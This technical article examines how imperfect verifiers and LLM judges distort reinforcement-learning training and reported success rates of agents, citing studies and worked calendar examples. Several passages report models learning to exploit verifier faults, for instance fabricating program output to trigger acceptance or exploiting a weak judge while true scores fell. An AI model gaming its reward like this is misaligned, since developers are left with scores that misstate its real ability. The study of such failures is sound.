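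How errors are distributed within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems, each with three tests. They flipped test results at a rate of 10% in four ways. They scored the model by the average share of tests it passed on 90 validation problems, with a deduction for badly formatted answers.

| What each flip reversed | Final score |
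|---|---|
| Nothing (correct labels) | 0.884 |
| Every test result for the whole group | 0.883 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 |
| Every test result for one attempt | 0.863 |
| A single test result for one attempt | 0.852 |

Reversing the whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A,

or 0.8A when p is 0.1. Nine times in ten, the ranking of attempts within the group is exactly right. Flips that affect one attempt can scramble the ranking in many more groups. Most of these settings had only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

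With whole-group flips, late scores stayed within about one point of clean training at flip rates up to 20% and within two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are uncertain, and the interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, whereas a verifier that rejects form entries makes the same error every time. They note that their controlled tests do not model such persistent errors.

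### Errors that a model can learn to avoid or trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random verifier errors with errors tied to a feature of the answer. They trained two models to add and subtract lists of decimal numbers, a task whose answers a program can always check, and built faults into the verifier. The table shows the percentage of new questions each model answered correctly in one attempt. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

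| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains a polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
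| Accepts any answer that contains a word linked to code | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The format fault hardly reduced accuracy, because the models stopped using the rejected format and answered correctly in another. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

These scores count right answers in any format, so they don't show that the model has abandoned one. An assistant trained with the drag-only verifier could likewise score well after it had stopped using the form. But it would fail on a phone where dragging doesn't work, and it would succeed less often elsewhere if the form was more reliable than dragging. If the assistant were trained on a phone where dragging doesn't work, the verifier would reject every success and the assistant would learn nothing. Egashira and colleagues make the same point about a verifier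 that rejects everything from one subject area.

False positives were more damaging because the models could learn to produce them. The verifier that accepted near misses was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Every attempt in a group then received the same reward, so training stalled. The two word-based faults had different results because models that adopted the polite opening still did the arithmetic, while models that adopted the code-related word wrote a program and made up its output.

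To predict which faults cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues average the true advantage of all the attempts that contain the trigger. A trigger that is common at the start tends to cause a plateau if this average is positive and a collapse if it is negative. In the calendar example, consider the verifier that accepts any attempt with the right date on screen. That trigger occurs in 40 successes and ten unsaved forms, so its average advantage is

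(40 × 1.22 − 10 × 0.82) / 50 ≈ +0.8.

Training should therefore plateau once the assistant has learned to put the right date on the screen every time, because no group would then contain a contrast from which it could learn to save.

The error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how training would turn out. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse training. Using a correct verifier at every tenth step mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

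Judges can have exploitable faults that nobody introduced on purpose. Plesner and colleagues replaced the Python tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy finished at 0.869, close to the 0.884 of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct attempts, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each result comes from a single run. Gupta and Joshi describe a more severe case, in which a judge accepted answers with no content and five of ten training runs collapsed after the policy learned to exploit this.

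Not every natural false positive leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026) reports on training models from three families with test suites that accept some wrong programs. Wrong programs that passed the tests became no more common during training in any family, and in one they seemed to become rarer.

### What repairing false negatives gains

In mathematics, many false negatives come from the way an answer is written. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. An answer counted as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such answers found one mistake. The usual causes of these wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer and differences in formatting or notation.

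These errors waste training questions. Early in training, the checker marked every attempt wrong on about 50% of the questions, although the model had failed every attempt on only about 35%. On the other 15%, at least one attempt was right, but GRPO could not learn from them because all the attempts got the same reward.

Xu and colleagues trained a small model to re-examine answers that the checker had rejected. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions for which the checker had wrongly rejected answers.

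| Test | Checker alone | With rejected answers re-examined |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% |

Nearly all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. The loss on AMC was one question. The other three tests used the original checker, so their scores may not reflect some improvement on answers it can't recognise. The results support repairing false negatives where they are common, but they don't show that doing so makes a model much better at mathematics in general.

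### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies, some of which conclude that imperfect rewards are good enough, while others conclude that they are destructive. They attribute most of this disagreement to the kind of error, and found that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can discover and reproduce the error. In one study, reversing the rewards for a random 40% of questions reduced a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, which replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, accuracy fell steadily as the share of replacements grew.

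J does not fully explain how wrong labels affect training, even when the errors are random. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Conversely, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers still dispute why, but the model may have already seen the problems. Improvement during training is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

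The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and Gupta and Joshi found none that measured how verifier errors affect training on long agent tasks.

A developer who has measured ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ can try to correct for the errors during training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both rates from a small labelled set. On a set of programming problems, its correction raised one model's accuracy from 9.01% to 10.50% and another's from 8.55% to 8.68%. The method assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. It can't restore route B, because it uses only the verdict and the two overall rates, and so treats all rejected attempts alike, whether they saved a form entry or failed.

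### How errors distort a reported success rate

Even when nobody trains on the verdicts, wrong labels distort the success rate that a developer reports. Suppose S attempts truly succeed, the verifier accepts V attempts, and T attempts are in both groups. Recall is T/S and precision is T/V, so

recall / precision = V/S = reported success rate / true success rate.

The calendar assistant truly succeeds 40% of the time. The drag-only verifier has a ratio of 0.5, so it reports a success rate of 20%. The verifier that looks for the right date on screen has a ratio of 1.25, so it reports 50%.

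The reported success rate equals the true rate multiplied by the ratio of recall to precision. On the web-agent attempts that Lù and colleagues had experts label, the benchmarks' own rules had 55.9% recall and 83.8% precision, a ratio of 0.67. Their most precise judge had 83.1% recall and 69.8% precision, a ratio of 1.19. With a true success rate of about 27%, the reported rate would be roughly 18% using the rules and 32% using the judge.

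A ratio of 1 means only that the two kinds of error cancel out. A verifier that accepted the 20 correct drags and 20 failed drags would report exactly 40%, even though half the attempts it accepted had failed and it rejected every saved form entry.

Errors can also hide differences between agents. If the true success rate is η, the reported rate is ρ⁺ + Jη. If the error rates are the same for two agents, the reported difference between them is J times the true difference.

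### Rescoring a web agent

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* shows how much a reported success rate can depend on the verifier. Microsoft's researchers used the Universal Verifier to rescore attempts by Fara-7B, a small computer-use agent, and by an agent built on GPT-5. The table compares the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts with those of each benchmark's own verifier.

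| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's own verifier | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |

On WebVoyager, Fara-7B's success rate falls by about half, and GPT-5's lead over it grows from 16 to 33 points. Part of the fall comes from the definition of success, since 49.0% of Fara-7B's attempts passed on the process score.

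The 37.9% is probably lower than the true success rate, because the Universal Verifier rejected 32% of successes and accepted only 1% of failures on 140 attempts that also came from Fara-7B.

### Correcting a rate with a small labelled sample

Error rates like these make it possible to correct the reported figure. If p is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, then p = ρ⁺ + Jη, so

η = (p − ρ⁺) / J.

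Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, together with a confidence interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to estimate both error rates from attempts labelled by both a human and the judge.

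Suppose the calendar developer has 5,000 new attempts and checks 200 of them at random. The judge accepted 68 of the 80 that succeeded, so ρ⁻ is 0.15. It also accepted 18 of the 120 that failed, so ρ⁺ is also 0.15, and J is 0.7. If the judge accepts 43% of all 5,000 attempts, the corrected success rate is (0.43 − 0.15)/0.7, or 40%.

The uncertainty is about seven points either way because the error rates come from a small sample. The 200 human labels alone would give about as precise an estimate, so the formula saves work only if the developer can reuse the error rates. The formula also becomes unstable when J is small, because it divides any error in the numerator by J.

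*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares this estimator with PPI++, which takes the success rate in the human-labelled sample and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's acceptance rate on all attempts and its acceptance rate on the sample. In the calendar example, PPI++ would reduce the uncertainty to about five points. It also performed better in simulations with weak judges, but it needs human labels for each agent the developer evaluates.

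### When the agent changes

For Fara-7B on WebVoyager, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.379 − 0.01)/0.67, or about 55%, which lies between the two published figures. With the same error rates, it gives GPT-5 a success rate of (0.710 − 0.01)/0.67, or about 104%, which is impossible. Chance and differences between the benchmarks may explain part of this, but the Universal Verifier probably also misses a smaller share of GPT-5's successes than of Fara-7B's.

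Fiedler measured how much a judge's reliability can vary between the models it grades. Two judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to mathematics and biology questions.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

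In biology, using one set of error rates for both models could make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates. This requires human labels for every model, which removes much of the saving.

A new route can produce the same reversal. For the original calendar assistant, the drag-only verifier has a ρ⁻ of 0.5, so the formula correctly doubles the reported success rate from 20% to 40%. Suppose a new version succeeds in 60 attempts out of 100, 12 by dragging and 48 with the form. The verifier accepts 12%, and the old correction doubles this to 24%. The true success rate has risen from 40% to 60%, but the corrected rate has fallen from 40% to 24%.

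Training against the verifier causes the opposite error. If the assistant has learned to use only drags and succeeds 60% of the time, the verifier accepts every success, and the old correction doubles the measured rate from 60% to 120%.

A fresh random sample of the new version's attempts avoids both mistakes, provided it includes attempts the verifier rejected. The developer should also record which route each attempt took. The drag-only verifier rejects every attempt that used the form, whether or not it succeeded, so J is 0 for those attempts and the formula would divide by zero. The developer then has to estimate route B's success rate from the human labels alone, or replace the verifier.
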